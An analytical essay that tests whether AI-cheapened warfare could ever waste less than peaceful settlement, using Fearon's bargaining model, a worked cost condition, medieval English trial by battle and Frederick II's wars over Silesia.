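# Whether advanced AI could make war an efficient way to resolve disputes

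## The argument and the bargaining model it must answer

Bargaining theory, a part of international relations, treats war as one way to divide something two sides both want, such as a province, a waterway or control of a government. They could instead agree to the division a war would produce and avoid the deaths, destruction and expense of fighting. Theorists in this tradition therefore hold that two states should nearly always have some settlement that both prefer to war, and they try to explain why wars happen anyway.

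A newer argument about artificial intelligence (AI) would, if it is right, be an exception to that theory. Agreements also take time and money, because diplomats have to negotiate them, legislatures have to ratify them, inspectors have to monitor them, and both sides usually keep armies in case they fail. If AI made fighting very cheap but left making and keeping agreements as slow and expensive as before, a war could use fewer resources than the peace it replaced. Fighting would then be efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that it would waste the least.

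The argument seems to have no standard statement, and people who accept one part of it often do not accept the rest. The full argument runs as follows.

1. Two sides dispute something valuable, and they can either fight over it or settle.
2. Settling uses up resources. The sides must reach an agreement, ratify it, monitor it and keep it, and they may have to stay armed to protect it.
3. AI will make fighting much cheaper, because machines will replace soldiers and software will do the work of staffs and analysts.
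4. AI will not make settling cheaper to the same degree, because law, bureaucracy and economic obstacles set most of its cost.
5. A war, once over, leaves less to settle than there was before.
6. So in some disputes fighting will cost less in total than the cheapest settlement available, and war will be the efficient choice.

Premise 5 is easy to leave out, and the conclusion fails without it.

### Who holds which part

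Premise 3 is the easiest to find in existing writing. Contributors to online forums about AI risk have reasoned that a capable system costs almost nothing to copy because it is software, and that leaders will expect few deaths from a war they think will stay inside computer networks. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay on the military use of forecasting systems, raises the possibility that such systems lower a great power's cost of attacking a small one. The same essay suggests that AI could make international institutions and contracts cheaper, which counts against premise 4.

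National security officials have a more political version of this worry. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, drew on interviews with senior figures in the field, who warned of a future in which AI shortens the time for decisions, makes war less politically damaging for leaders and makes "riskless warfare" seem normal. Some also feared that governments would use AI to manipulate information on a large scale and drive a population to war. The interviewees were describing what might happen, and none expressed confidence that they could predict it. Political damage here means the votes or standing leaders lose, or the protest they face, when they send people to die. It can shrink while the destruction stays the same or grows.

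Two other points in the paper weaken the case for efficient war. Pruet and colleagues list better diplomacy among the possible effects of AI, and they leave open whether AI will surpass people at negotiating tactics as well as at strategy. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it, and he compared their position to that of someone served a feast with their jaw wired shut. Bureaucracy slows armies too, so anyone who argues that slow institutions make settlements expensive has to explain why equally slow armed forces would adopt cheap warfare quickly.

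The academic work closest to the argument is *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), which is not about AI. It applies economists' tools for explaining lawsuits to land disputes between white settlers and American Indians. In its model, as The American Conservative summarises it, whether the two groups fought or bargained depended on the relative cost of each. Superior weapons on one side made violence more likely, and land rights that other tribes recognised made a bargain more likely.

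The historical record broadly fits this argument. According to Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a short account of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and warfare then became the usual way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. The American Conservative notes that the Plains tribes followed the bison herds and found it hard to enforce claims to particular land, which made trade costlier and partly explains the change. In at least one body of historical work, then, people shifted from bargaining to fighting as the relative costs changed. This does not show that the fighting was efficient, because the people who chose it did not bear all of its costs.

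### War as a costly lottery

The argument must answer a bargaining model from the political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly yet recur. Fearon wrote that scholars had explained this in three ways: leaders are irrational, leaders who order a war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, or leaders who weigh every cost may still rationally fight. He pursued only the third explanation and treated each state as a single rational actor.

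He argued that earlier work of this kind did not explain why the two sides fought instead of agreeing beforehand on the result they expected, which would have spared them the deaths and expense of war. Pointing out that no world government exists to prevent war, or that each side expected to gain more than it lost, explains only why fighting could look attractive.

In the model, states A and B dispute a territory, and A receives a share x, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole territory. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a and B loses an amount b from the fighting itself. Both amounts are above zero and measured on the same scale as the territory.

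Suppose neither side minds risk. The lottery is worth p − a to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. It is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B will accept any division that gives A less than p + b. Both sides prefer any x between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the combined cost of fighting.

In Fearon's own illustration, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

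This reasoning does not depend on war being very costly. Fearon says that war is inefficient after the fact even when its costs are small, unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake. *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, likewise explains that a range of settlements exists whatever the exact costs and odds. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* observes that even a country almost certain to win would do better with a settlement that reflects its strength, because it would get the same result without the costs of fighting. Lower costs alone narrow the range of settlements but never close it. The argument for efficient war therefore needs something besides low costs, and it adds friction.

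The effect of AI on the two costs is uncertain. Lindsay's *The More Dismal Science* (2024) applies the bargaining model to military automation and finds that the bargaining range must shrink if AI lowers costs for both sides. But AI also helps each side destroy the other's forces, which raises costs and can widen the range again. Lindsay doubts that wars fought with AI will be costless. Fearon's a and b also measure losses relative to what the sides stand to gain, so they fall when the prize grows, even if casualties stay the same. Lindsay gives an example of how AI could enlarge a prize, which is that dependence on TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, might make Taiwan more important to the United States.

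Fearon's result requires three assumptions. The two states must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ; neither may be risk-seeking; and the thing in dispute must be divisible. The second assumption matters a great deal when the fighting itself brings only small losses. Fearon notes that when both sides dislike risk, a range of deals remains acceptable to both even if the fighting itself brings leaders no losses at all.

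To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose that A and B each value a share of a 100-point prize at the square root of that share, a common textbook way of representing caution. Suppose also that A has a 60% chance of winning a war that costs nothing to fight, destroys nothing and gives the winner the whole prize. A's gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as a guaranteed 36 points. B's is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same as a guaranteed 16. Both would accept any split that gave A at least 36 points and B at least 16, which leaves 48 points of room for a deal. Real states may be far less cautious than this, and a real war need not be all or nothing. But a cautious state that could lose everything in a war still has a reason to avoid it, even if the war is free to fight and destroys nothing.

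### Why states fight all the same

Fearon's first explanation is that one side may have private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misstate it. In the $100 game, if each player feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational leaders could in principle correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but they hold back because each side gains from looking stronger or more determined than it is, and because revealing their plans could spoil them.

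Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and judged its own untested army more accurately. It could not simply announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

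Fearon also worked through a case in which both sides agree on the odds of winning, but A does not know how much B minds fighting. A makes a single demand, and B either gives in or goes to war. A larger demand gets A more if B gives in, but it also makes B more likely to fight.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and A has a 60% chance of winning a war. A's cost of fighting is 10, and B's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. A then does best to demand 65, and the chance of war is 25%. If AI cuts A's cost to 2 and leaves B's unchanged, A's best demand rises to 69 and the chance of war to 45%. If AI instead cuts both sides' costs to a fifth, so that B's is between 0 and 4, the chance of war is 25% again. In this example, war becomes more likely when only A's cost falls. But every one of these wars is inefficient by the model's standard, because there was a deal both sides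 would have preferred, so more frequent war is not evidence that war is efficient.

Lindsay expects AI to make the information problem worse in some respects. Many plans for military AI depend on speed, stealth and surprise, and a state cannot reveal a hidden capability to gain leverage in a negotiation without helping its rival counter it. Sending robots also reveals little about an attacker's resolve. The target cannot tell whether the attacker uses them because they work best or because it fears casualties.

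Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot trust the other to keep it later. He describes three forms. Striking first may give a large advantage. Power may be shifting, so that the side that expects to become weaker prefers to fight a preventive war now. Or the disputed territory may itself be a source of strength, like the islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin demanded in 1939. The Finns feared he would use them to press for more.

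Lower war costs aggravate the first of these. No peace is self-enforcing if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when B strikes first by more than the combined cost of war. If war costs 20% of the prize, the gap must exceed 20 percentage points. If war costs 4%, a gap of five points is enough. Fearon notes that a lower cost of attacking narrows the bargaining range but does not create a commitment problem by itself.

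He finds the third explanation, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. When something seems impossible to share, as the Spanish throne did when France and Prussia quarreled over it before their war of 1870, states can still pay one another or link the dispute to another issue. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Even a dispute with only two possible outcomes could be settled by lottery, a method Mafia bosses have apparently used to hand out construction contracts and avoid internal wars.

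Fearon argues that domestic politics usually rules out such devices. Having two kings take turns ruling in Madrid would have broken so many conventions that no government could have carried it through. A defender of efficient war can accept this and reply that the losses from overcoming domestic obstacles count like any others. If they would exceed the losses from a war, the sides might waste less by fighting.

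### The condition for an efficient war

To test that reply one has to put friction into the model. Three quantities are enough:

- W, the cost of fighting, is everything the war destroys or uses up, added over both sides.
- S, the settlement cost, is what it takes to reach, ratify, monitor and keep the cheapest peaceful agreement actually available, including the arms needed to protect it.
- R is the settlement cost that remains after a war, for example for a peace treaty, an occupation or a guarded border.

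If the prize is worth V, a peaceful settlement leaves V − S for the two sides to share. A war leaves V − W − R between them, whoever wins. When neither side minds risk and the sides can divide the prize freely, some peaceful division satisfies both of them exactly when S is no larger than W + R. An efficient war is therefore one in which

W + R < S.

The odds of victory and the value of the prize affect who gets what, but not whether war or peace wastes less. Fearon's result is the special case in which S and R are zero, so any positive cost of fighting makes peace the better choice.

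Take a prize of 100 and a 60% chance that A wins, and let the two sides bear the costs of war equally.

| Situation | W | R | S | War leaves | Peace leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 0 | 6 | 80 | 94 |
| AI makes fighting cheap | 4 | 0 | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| The war leaves some settling to do | 4 | 3 | 6 | 93 | 94 |
| AI makes settling cheap as well | 4 | 0 | 2 | 96 | 98 |

Before AI, war is worth 50 to A (60 less 10) and 30 to B (40 less 10). Peace leaves 94 to divide, so any share for A between 50 and 64 satisfies both. When AI cuts W to 4, war is worth 58 to A and 38 to B. They now need at least 96 between them to accept peace, but the settlement leaves only 94, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. The argument succeeds in this case, because they do better by fighting even though both sides understand everything and neither is bluffing.

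This result is easily reversed. If the victor still has to spend 3 on a treaty or an occupation, war leaves 93, one less than peace. If AI reduces the cost of settling to 2, peace leaves 98, which is more than even a war that leaves nothing to settle.

War is efficient only if W is less than S − R, so fighting must cost less than it saves in later settling. If the same parliament must still ratify the treaty after the war, and the same inspectors must still watch the same border, R equals S and no war is efficient, however little it costs. Cheap weapons are enough only where fighting removes the obstacle to settlement, for instance by eliminating the party whose consent was hard to get. The argument therefore needs premise 5, which is hard to defend because a defeated people usually survives, and its resentment may make the next settlement more costly than the last.

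Three accounting errors can make a war look efficient when it is not. One is to count concessions as settlement costs. If A pays B for a strip of land, the payment transfers money from A to B without wasting any. Settlement costs, S, should include only the costs of lawyers, delay, inspectors and guards.

Another error is to compare the cost of a whole war with the cost of a single year of peace. If peace costs 0.3 a year forever and the sides discount the future at 5% a year, its total cost in today's terms is 6, and this is the figure to compare with the cost of the war. Arming for deterrence is one source of such costs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) presents a model in which states that arm to deter one another value the status quo less as a result.

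The third error is to infer S from the fact that war broke out. If a commitment problem prevents a deal, one could call the cost of settling infinite, but then every such war would be efficient by definition. The claim that such a war was efficient is informative only if someone can estimate the cost of what would have made a deal possible, such as a guarantor, a demilitarised zone, a verification system or a few more years of talks. If the sides could have obtained it for less than the war cost them, the war was wasteful, whatever their reasons for not doing so.

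### Efficient for whom

The condition adds up the losses of two states, but the people who choose a war often weigh gains and losses differently. Fearon set aside the case of leaders who gain from a war while the population bears the losses, though he called such mechanisms very important in practice. They matter more here than in his article because the officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed were particularly worried about political damage.

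In the first row of the table, W is 20 and S is 6. If each leader counts only a tenth of his own country's war losses but everything that settling uses up, war is worth 59 to A's leader and 39 to B's, or 98 together. A settlement leaves only 94, so no division satisfies both leaders, and they fight a war that destroys 14 more than peace would have used up. This result depends on the leaders counting the settlement losses in full. If they counted only a tenth of those too, a deal would be possible again. The assumption is plausible, because a leader personally endures a bruising fight over a treaty but is usually not among the casualties of a war.

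The American frontier seems to have been a case of this. Between 1790 and 1840, most settlers who tried to take Indian land by force had to fight in person or with the help of a local militia, and treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the following three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. Reason connects the change with the standing army established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. The American Conservative puts more weight on the army after the Civil War, and adds that it created officials whose careers and budgets depended on continued fighting. The frontier was also moving onto land with less certain ownership in the same period, so the counts cannot isolate the army's share of the change. Nor do they show how freely the tribes signed the treaties. The army reduced the expense and danger of war for the people who wanted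 the land by shifting them to taxpayers and soldiers, but these figures don't show that the total expense and danger fell.

AI could move costs in the same way. A government that sends machines in place of soldiers saves lives on its own side, and that does reduce W. In *Blood and Robots*, Gartzke considers whether conflict would then have no human cost. Lindsay suggests it might still have one, because a target that gains little by shooting at robots may attack civilians instead. He cites research in which militants under drone attack tended to attack civilians more.

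War also harms neighbouring countries, which take in refugees, lose trade or live with the wreckage. In the second row of the table, the loss from war is 2 points smaller than the loss from peace. If war also does 5 points of damage to countries outside the dispute, its total loss is 9, against 6 for peace, and a war that was efficient for both belligerents is wasteful for the world. Settlements can harm outsiders too, and a fair comparison has to include that damage.

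So the word "efficient" needs an owner. A war may be efficient for the leader who decides on it, for the two states taken together, or for everyone it affects, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The argument in its interesting form is about the two states, with the harm to outsiders stated alongside. To judge whether a particular war meets that standard, or whether a future one could, it is necessary to answer three questions:

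1. What blocked a settlement, and how much would it have cost to overcome the obstacle?
2. What did the fighting cost the two sides, and what did it cost others?
3. Did the fighting settle the dispute, or did the sides still have to negotiate, occupy or stand guard afterwards?

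## Trial by battle and the eighteenth-century pitched battle

For more than a century after the Norman Conquest of 1066, English judges who could not tell which of two people had the better right to a piece of land usually ordered a fight. Each side sent a man into an arena with a club and a small shield, and the side whose man won got the land. The economist Peter Leeson (2011), in *Trial by Battle*, defended this practice as a sensible response to laws that made land very hard to sell. If he is right, violence in at least one place substituted for a blocked market and wasted less than the alternatives.

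In *The Verdict of Battle* (2012), the legal scholar James Whitman similarly argued that eighteenth-century European monarchs treated a pitched battle as a kind of legal proceeding and agreed to abide by the result. His main example is Prussia's seizure of Silesia, an Austrian province over which the two states then fought two more wars.

### Why land was hard to sell

In Norman England a tenant held his land from a lord, who held it from a greater lord, and so on up to the king. In return the tenant owed services such as military duty, farm work or produce. He could sell the land either by having the buyer replace him as the lord's tenant, or by remaining the lord's tenant and making the buyer a tenant of his own.

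Both kinds of sale could harm people who had no part in them. An heir might lose his inheritance, or inherit only the right to a small service because the buyer had paid mostly up front. A lord might get a tenant less able to serve him, or lose his right to take the land back when a tenant died without heirs. Gifts to monasteries hurt lords most, because religious houses usually owed nothing but prayers. Sellers therefore faced customary pressure, backed in some areas by law, to get the consent of their lord and their heirs, and a lord could veto any gift to the Church.

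Leeson connects these rules to the Coase theorem from economics. If trading costs nothing, the person who values a property most will end up with it, because they can buy it from whoever the court gives it to. If trading is too expensive, the property stays with the person the court chose, even if someone else values it more. Getting the consent of lords and heirs was a settlement cost in the sense used here, and Leeson treats it as high enough to stop most sales, though he gives no figure for it.

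Judges also had little evidence. A claimant had to obtain a royal order called a writ of right and produce a witness who would swear to his connection with the land. This kept out some baseless claims but often left the judge with two believable stories. Leeson thinks trial by battle worked because the person who valued the land more would usually pay for a better fighter, though officially the battle revealed whom God favoured.

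### Champions as bids

In disputes over land, the champion who fought for the claimant was supposed to be a witness to the claimant's title. The tenant, who held the land, could send anyone he liked. In practice courts ignored the fact that many champions were professionals, and they dropped the witness requirement in 1275.

Good fighters cost more. In the thirteenth century the Abbot of Glastonbury agreed to pay Henry of Fernberg £20 in instalments, with the last due only if he struck his opponent at least once. John of Smerill was to get only £8 for a win, and nothing if he failed to land a blow. A rich litigant could also buy up the supply. The Abbot of Meaux hired seven champions for a dispute over fishing rights, so that his rival, the Abbot of St Mary's in York, could hire only a second-rate one. Nobody needed a lord's consent to hire a champion, so the market in fighters stayed open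 even though the market in land was nearly closed.

The fights themselves did limited damage. The rules prescribed clubs instead of swords or lances, and a losing champion could end the fight by crying "craven", though he then paid a £3 fine and lost the right to testify in other people's cases. The historian M. J. Russell, whose archival work Leeson relies on, found only one champion who died in a land dispute.

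To see how hiring champions resembled bidding, take Leeson's two imaginary litigants, Eustace and Osbert. Osbert holds a farm that Eustace claims. Suppose that the farm is worth £60 to Eustace, who is the better farmer, and £40 to Osbert. In Leeson's model each man's chance of winning equals his share of the total that the two spend on champions, and each keeps adding money until one more pound buys only one more pound's worth of chance. If Eustace spends d and Osbert spends t, this gives two equations:

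60t / (d + t)² = 1 and 40d / (d + t)² = 1.

Dividing one by the other shows that the two men spend in proportion to what the land is worth to them. Eustace spends £14.40 and Osbert £9.60, so Eustace wins 60% of the time. In general, if the land is worth H to one man and L to the other, they spend a total of HL/(H + L), which here is £24.

The judges could have held an ordinary auction instead. Bidding would have risen until Osbert dropped out at £40, and Eustace would have got the farm for certain. Leeson objects that somebody would receive the £40. If the money goes to the loser, people will bring false claims to be bought off. If it goes to the judge or the king, officials will have a reason to pretend that they cannot tell who owns the land. He therefore measures the harm from false claims by the total the two sides bid, and adds the value lost when the land goes to the wrong man.

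| Method | Spent by the two | Chance that Osbert gets the farm | Expected loss from that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | £40 | 0% | £0 | £40 |
| Trial by battle | £24 | 40% | £8 | £32 |
| Drawing lots | £0 | 50% | £10 | £10 |

Leeson's comparison covers the first two rows. Battle is cheaper in this example, and in his model it is cheaper whenever the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

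This result depends on counting each pound bid in an auction as a pound of cost, which is unusual because a bid is only a transfer. Leeson accepts this and counts bids only because they encourage false claims, but nothing shows that each pound of bids leads to a full pound of harm. In the example, battle and auction both cost £20 if each pound of bids leads to half a pound of harm, and the auction is better if it leads to less.

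Drawing lots, which Fearon mentioned as a way to settle all-or-nothing disputes, looks cheaper still. By Leeson's formulas, battle is never the cheapest of the three methods, whatever the two valuations are. But his measure is unreliable here, because lots would give a man with no right to his neighbour's farm an even chance of getting it for nothing. If Osbert were such a man, he could expect to gain £20 from drawing lots but only £6.40 from a battle, after paying his champion. So battle's advantage over a lottery, if it had one, was that it made false claims expensive.

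### Wealth and missing records

How much a person will pay for a champion also depends on how much money he has. Slate's *The Economics of Westeros* (2014), an article on real trials by combat, raises the possibility that the land went to whoever would pay for the best champion. In the example, if Eustace can raise only £5, Osbert does best to spend about £9, and Eustace wins only 35% of the time even though the farm is worth more to him than to Osbert.

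Leeson has several replies. Courts seem to have barred battle between people of widely differing status, who would usually have differed in wealth too. A poor litigant could in principle borrow, although it is unclear whether anyone lent money for champions. A lord who thought his tenant the more productive farmer had a reason to help him pay. Leeson also points out that all markets favour people with money to some degree. That is true, but it is a weaker defence than it seems, because he claims that battle sent land to the person who could use it best, and favouring the rich makes that less likely.

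The larger difficulty is that nobody can test Leeson's argument directly, because no data survive on what litigants in general spent on champions or what a disputed field was worth to each of them. He has to rely on indirect signs, such as the fact that few people kept a champion on permanent retainer, which they might have done if false claims had constantly threatened their land. He concedes that they may have been unable to afford it, or may have found champions easy to hire at short notice. One of the few exceptions, recorded on British History Online, was a bishop of Hereford who agreed in 1276 to pay Thomas de Bruges what seems to be a retaining fee of 6s. 8d. a year.

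The auction model also fits nonviolent lawsuits. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (2005) analyses a court that does not know who owns a disputed asset and awards it to whichever side presents the better case, so the parties in effect bid by hiring skilful attorneys. If lawyers can serve as bids, the model alone cannot explain why medieval judges used armed champions. Leeson's explanation is that crowds enjoyed the fights, which turned part of the cost into a benefit. When the parties settled at the last moment, judges sometimes had the champions exchange a few blows anyway for the spectators.

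### Most litigants did not fight

Such last-minute settlements were common. Russell identified 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123, about one in five of all the cases. These numbers are a rough guide at best. They come from the decades after the period Leeson sets out to explain, and they mix criminal and civil cases, with only 38 of the fights in civil ones. Some battles never took place because a party died or failed to appear, and some records may be lost. Russell thought fuller records would put the share of cases without a fight between two-thirds and three-quarters.

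The bargaining model predicts this pattern. Once Eustace and Osbert have hired their champions, they have spent the money and can both judge the odds. Eustace values the farm at £60, so his 60% chance of winning it is worth £36, and he would pay up to £24 more to have it for certain. Osbert values the farm at £40, so his 40% chance is worth £16. If Eustace pays Osbert between £16 and £24 to give up his claim, both are better off than if they let the champions fight.

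In the reign of Henry II, Juliana and Godfrey de Shobnall settled a land dispute after their champions had entered the arena. Juliana got one acre at once, and Godfrey paid her twenty shillings. He kept the rest of the land for life, after which it would pass to her and her heirs. In another twelfth-century case, the champions of a prior and a knight named Edward fought until both sat down exhausted, and their employers made peace. Edward kept the land for a yearly payment of nineteen shillings. The prior did not know that Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight, so he settled for less than he could have demanded. Private information affected the terms but did not prevent a deal.

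These compromises raise a difficulty for the rest of the theory. The Shobnalls divided the land, set a price and agreed on who would inherit it, which is the sort of bargain that feudal consents are supposed to have blocked. If litigants could make such a bargain on the day of the fight, it is unclear why they could not have made it earlier, without champions. Perhaps the lawsuit made a settlement possible by giving them a court to hold them to their word, and the champions mainly influenced the price. The sheriff presided over the Shobnalls' agreement, and Godfrey swore before the county court that he would not cheat Juliana or her heirs of the land.

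### The jury option of 1179

At the Council of Windsor in 1179, Henry II's government introduced the grand assize, which let a tenant defending his land against a claim refuse battle and have a jury of twelve knights of the shire decide the case. Most tenants chose the jury. Battles over land became rare during the thirteenth century and had more or less died out by its end, although England did not formally abolish the procedure until 1819.

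Leeson sees this as the best evidence for his theory. Between about 1175 and 1200 the consent rules largely disappeared, and land became much easier to sell. Historians agree on the period but not the cause. Some emphasise the move of land cases from lords' courts to royal courts, and others emphasise new legal actions that stopped lords from evicting buyers. If a market could now correct a court's mistakes, nobody needed an expensive procedure to avoid them, so battle lost its purpose when Leeson's theory predicts it would.

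The timing also fits other explanations. Henry II's reforms changed the courts and the land law together, so one cannot separate their effects. A jury of local knights might also have known who had farmed a field and whose father had held it, which was the evidence that judges had lacked. On this account, battle declined because courts got better at finding the rightful owner, whether or not land was easier to sell. Juries were popular with tenants, but tenants were the people in possession of the land, and the method they preferred was not necessarily the least wasteful.

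Trial by battle, as Leeson describes it, is still the historical example that comes closest to efficient fighting. The law obstructed trade, the fighting used few resources, and its result lasted. But most disputes ended in compromise, and most tenants chose another way to settle them once one was available.

### Battle as a verdict between monarchs

Whitman thinks that states once settled disputes in a similar way. From roughly the early eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, he argues, rulers went to war mainly to acquire territory and other property, and lawyers regarded a pitched battle as an accepted way to decide who should have it. In a passage that appears in *The Verdict of Battle*, a post about the book in The American Conservative, he describes battle as a "tacit contract of chance", a wager whose result both sides agreed to respect.

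The supposed benefit was restraint. If both sides accepted that the army left on the field had won, a ruler only had to make the other army retreat, not destroy it or lay waste to the enemy's country. Diplomats would then take the victory into account when they negotiated the peace. Such a custom would have helped meet the condition for an efficient war by reducing the losses from both the fighting and whatever settling remained afterwards.

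Whitman believes the custom collapsed when wars were no longer fought over dynastic property but over how people should live and who had the right to rule. A king could wager a province because he would still be king if he lost it, but a republic and a monarchy that each denied the other's right to exist had nothing they could safely wager. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, neither side treated the battles as having decided who should have Alsace and Lorraine. Germany claimed them as ethnically German, and France rejected the transfer, arguing that their inhabitants had freely chosen to be French.

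Other evidence also suggests that rulers took the law of war seriously. Hathaway, Holste and colleagues (2018), in *War Manifestos*, study documents from five centuries in which sovereigns set out their just causes for going to war. But rulers could care about legal reasons without accepting a battle as a judgment. According to *Regular War and Resort to Force in the Enlightenment*, Christian Wolff and Emer de Vattel, two of the leading theorists of the period, connected the justice of a cause with the practice of publishing manifestos that gave plausible reasons for war, rather than understanding it by analogy with a legal trial. Their view concerns the grounds for starting a war, so it does not contradict Whitman's claim about the effect of winning a battle, but it suggests that the courtroom comparison was less natural at the time than it sounds now.

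### Silesia

The Habsburg ruler Charles VI died in 1740 and left his lands to his daughter, Maria Theresa, but several other states contested her right to inherit them. That December Frederick II of Prussia occupied Silesia, her richest province, which produced about a tenth of the Habsburgs' income. The National Interest's *On the Fritz* describes his gamble that Austria would accept the loss of a province it could neither defend nor recover. Maria Theresa decided to drive him out. The obstacle to a settlement was therefore her refusal to give up Silesia, not a slow or expensive procedure for ceding territory.

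Frederick won a first battle at Mollwitz in April 1741, but lost many men. On 17 May 1742 the two armies met again at Chotusitz in Bohemia, with between 25,000 and 30,000 men on each side. The fighting was over by noon, when the Austrian commander, Charles of Lorraine, withdrew and left some of his heavy guns behind. About 5,000 to 7,000 men on each side were dead, wounded or missing, and the Prussians took another 1,200 prisoners. The two armies together lost about one man in five in a single morning, so Chotusitz was far more destructive than a trial by battle between two men with clubs, even allowing for the size of the prize.

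Less than four weeks later, on 11 June, the Treaty of Breslau gave Frederick most of Silesia. According to Whitman, even Maria Theresa, the loser, respected this as a verdict and regarded the conquest as legitimate because Frederick had won at Mollwitz and Chotusitz.

The military situation suggests that the peace had less to do with law. Charles could still march on Prague after the battle, and the Prussians could still threaten Vienna. Maria Theresa was also at war with France and Bavaria, and a truce with Prussia let her turn on them. A French victory over the Austrians at Sahay, a week after Chotusitz, gave her another reason to make peace with one of her enemies. Frederick was short of money and men and suspected that France was about to make a separate peace. Both rulers had good reasons to stop fighting in June 1742 even if neither regarded the battle as binding, and the Habsburgs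 continued to want Silesia back for decades.

The peace lasted two years before Frederick, the winner, broke it. In August 1744 he invaded Bohemia with more than 70,000 men, and he took Prague the following month. The second war ended in 1745, and a third began in 1756 as part of the Seven Years' War. On 22 November 1757 an Austrian army defeated the Prussians outside Breslau, the Silesian capital, and the city's garrison surrendered three days later. On 5 December Frederick reversed the result by beating a much larger Austrian force at Leuthen, in the same province. The two sides lost more than 40,000 men killed, wounded or captured in these two battles. In 1761 the Austrians stormed Schweidnitz, a fortress central to the Prussian position in Silesia, and the Prussians retook it the next year after a two-month siege.

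The Peace of Hubertusburg in February 1763 restored the borders of 1756, so Silesia stayed Prussian. *Who won the Seven Years' War?*, a Katholische Akademie in Bayern lecture on that year's peace treaties, concludes that none of the main combatants had achieved its aims in Europe. Austria had not recovered Silesia, though it had reconquered part of it and held the fortress of Glatz until the end of the war. Frederick had secretly hoped to gain all or part of Saxony and got none of it. People at the Prussian court were already asking why Europe had gone to war only to put everything back as it was.

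One detail in this history does support Whitman. The Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation to which most German states belonged, joined the war against Frederick after he invaded Saxony in 1756. According to Katholische Akademie in Bayern, the Empire fought to free Saxony and restore constitutional order, not to recover Silesia, which Austria had long since ceded under international law. Other German states thus seem to have accepted Frederick's title to the province, although Austria still tried to take it back.

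### How often battles decided anything

The historian David Bell, who reviewed Whitman's book in The New Republic, doubts that Silesia is typical. (Bell disclosed that the book criticizes his own history of the Napoleonic period.) Prussia and Austria both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which was weak but gave its members a common legal framework and a habit of litigation that had little equivalent elsewhere in Europe. Where no such framework existed, losers often rejected the result. France refused for about sixty years to accept the 1688 overthrow of King James II of England, despite the war that followed. Most colonial and civil wars did not fit the pattern, nor did the wars of the French Revolution. After Waterloo, the most important battle of the period, the victors exiled Napoleon as a criminal instead of letting him concede and keep his throne.

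Bell also questions whether these wars were a sensible way to acquire property. They ruined nearly every state that fought them, and he attributes the bankruptcy that brought on the French Revolution largely to military spending. Frederick himself nearly lost everything in the Seven Years' War and was saved when a ruler who admired him came to the Russian throne. Rulers fought for glory as well as land, and glory is hard to count as a gain to the two states together, since one king usually wins it at the other's expense. Bell does grant Whitman's narrower point that accepting the outcome of a war can be better than disputing it for decades.

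The military historian Russell Weigley had made a broader case in *The Age of Battles* (1991), which covers European warfare from Breitenfeld in 1631 to Waterloo in 1815. Commanders in this period sought great battles because they hoped to decide wars quickly and without excessive loss. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of his argument, most of the wars were still long and indecisive. A Modern War Institute review of Cathal J. Nolan's later book *The Allure of Battle* quotes Weigley's judgment that the losses "rose grotesquely out of proportion to anything their authors could hope to gain".

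Cathal Nolan's later book extends the argument into the twentieth century. He finds that decisive battles were rare in wars between great powers, and that with a few exceptions the side that had more men and resources and managed them better wore the other down. Even the famous Prussian victories over France in 1870 did not end the war. The French withdrew into Paris, and the Prussians had to starve and shell the city and contend with months of irregular warfare before it surrendered in January 1871.

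Whitman and Weigley are partly answering different questions. Whitman asks whether battles gave rulers a recognised title to what they had won and kept the violence within bounds, and an eighteenth-century battle could do both without ending the war. Weigley asks whether battles ended wars with tolerable losses. Weigley's test matters more for efficiency, because more men die if a battle has to be repeated. Silesia passes Whitman's test in part but fails Weigley's, because Frederick kept what he won in 1742 only after two more wars.

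### Why the first verdict held and the second did not

When a trial by battle ended, the judges announced the winner's title in public and the king ordered the sheriff to give him possession of the land without delay. A loser who refused to leave would have been defying a far stronger government. After Chotusitz, Maria Theresa had lost a province but still had an army and most of her income, and no authority stood above the two monarchs to hold either of them to the treaty. Two states that agreed to let machines fight in place of soldiers would face the same problem, since the loser would still have a population and an economy it could use to resist.

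The prize also made it harder to settle a war with one battle. A field won in an English court did little to help its new holder win the next lawsuit, but Silesia's taxes and recruits strengthened Prussia and weakened Austria. Each side therefore had reason to fear what the other would do with the province, and a single battle could not assure either that the other would respect the new border. Finland faced the same commitment problem over its islands in 1939.

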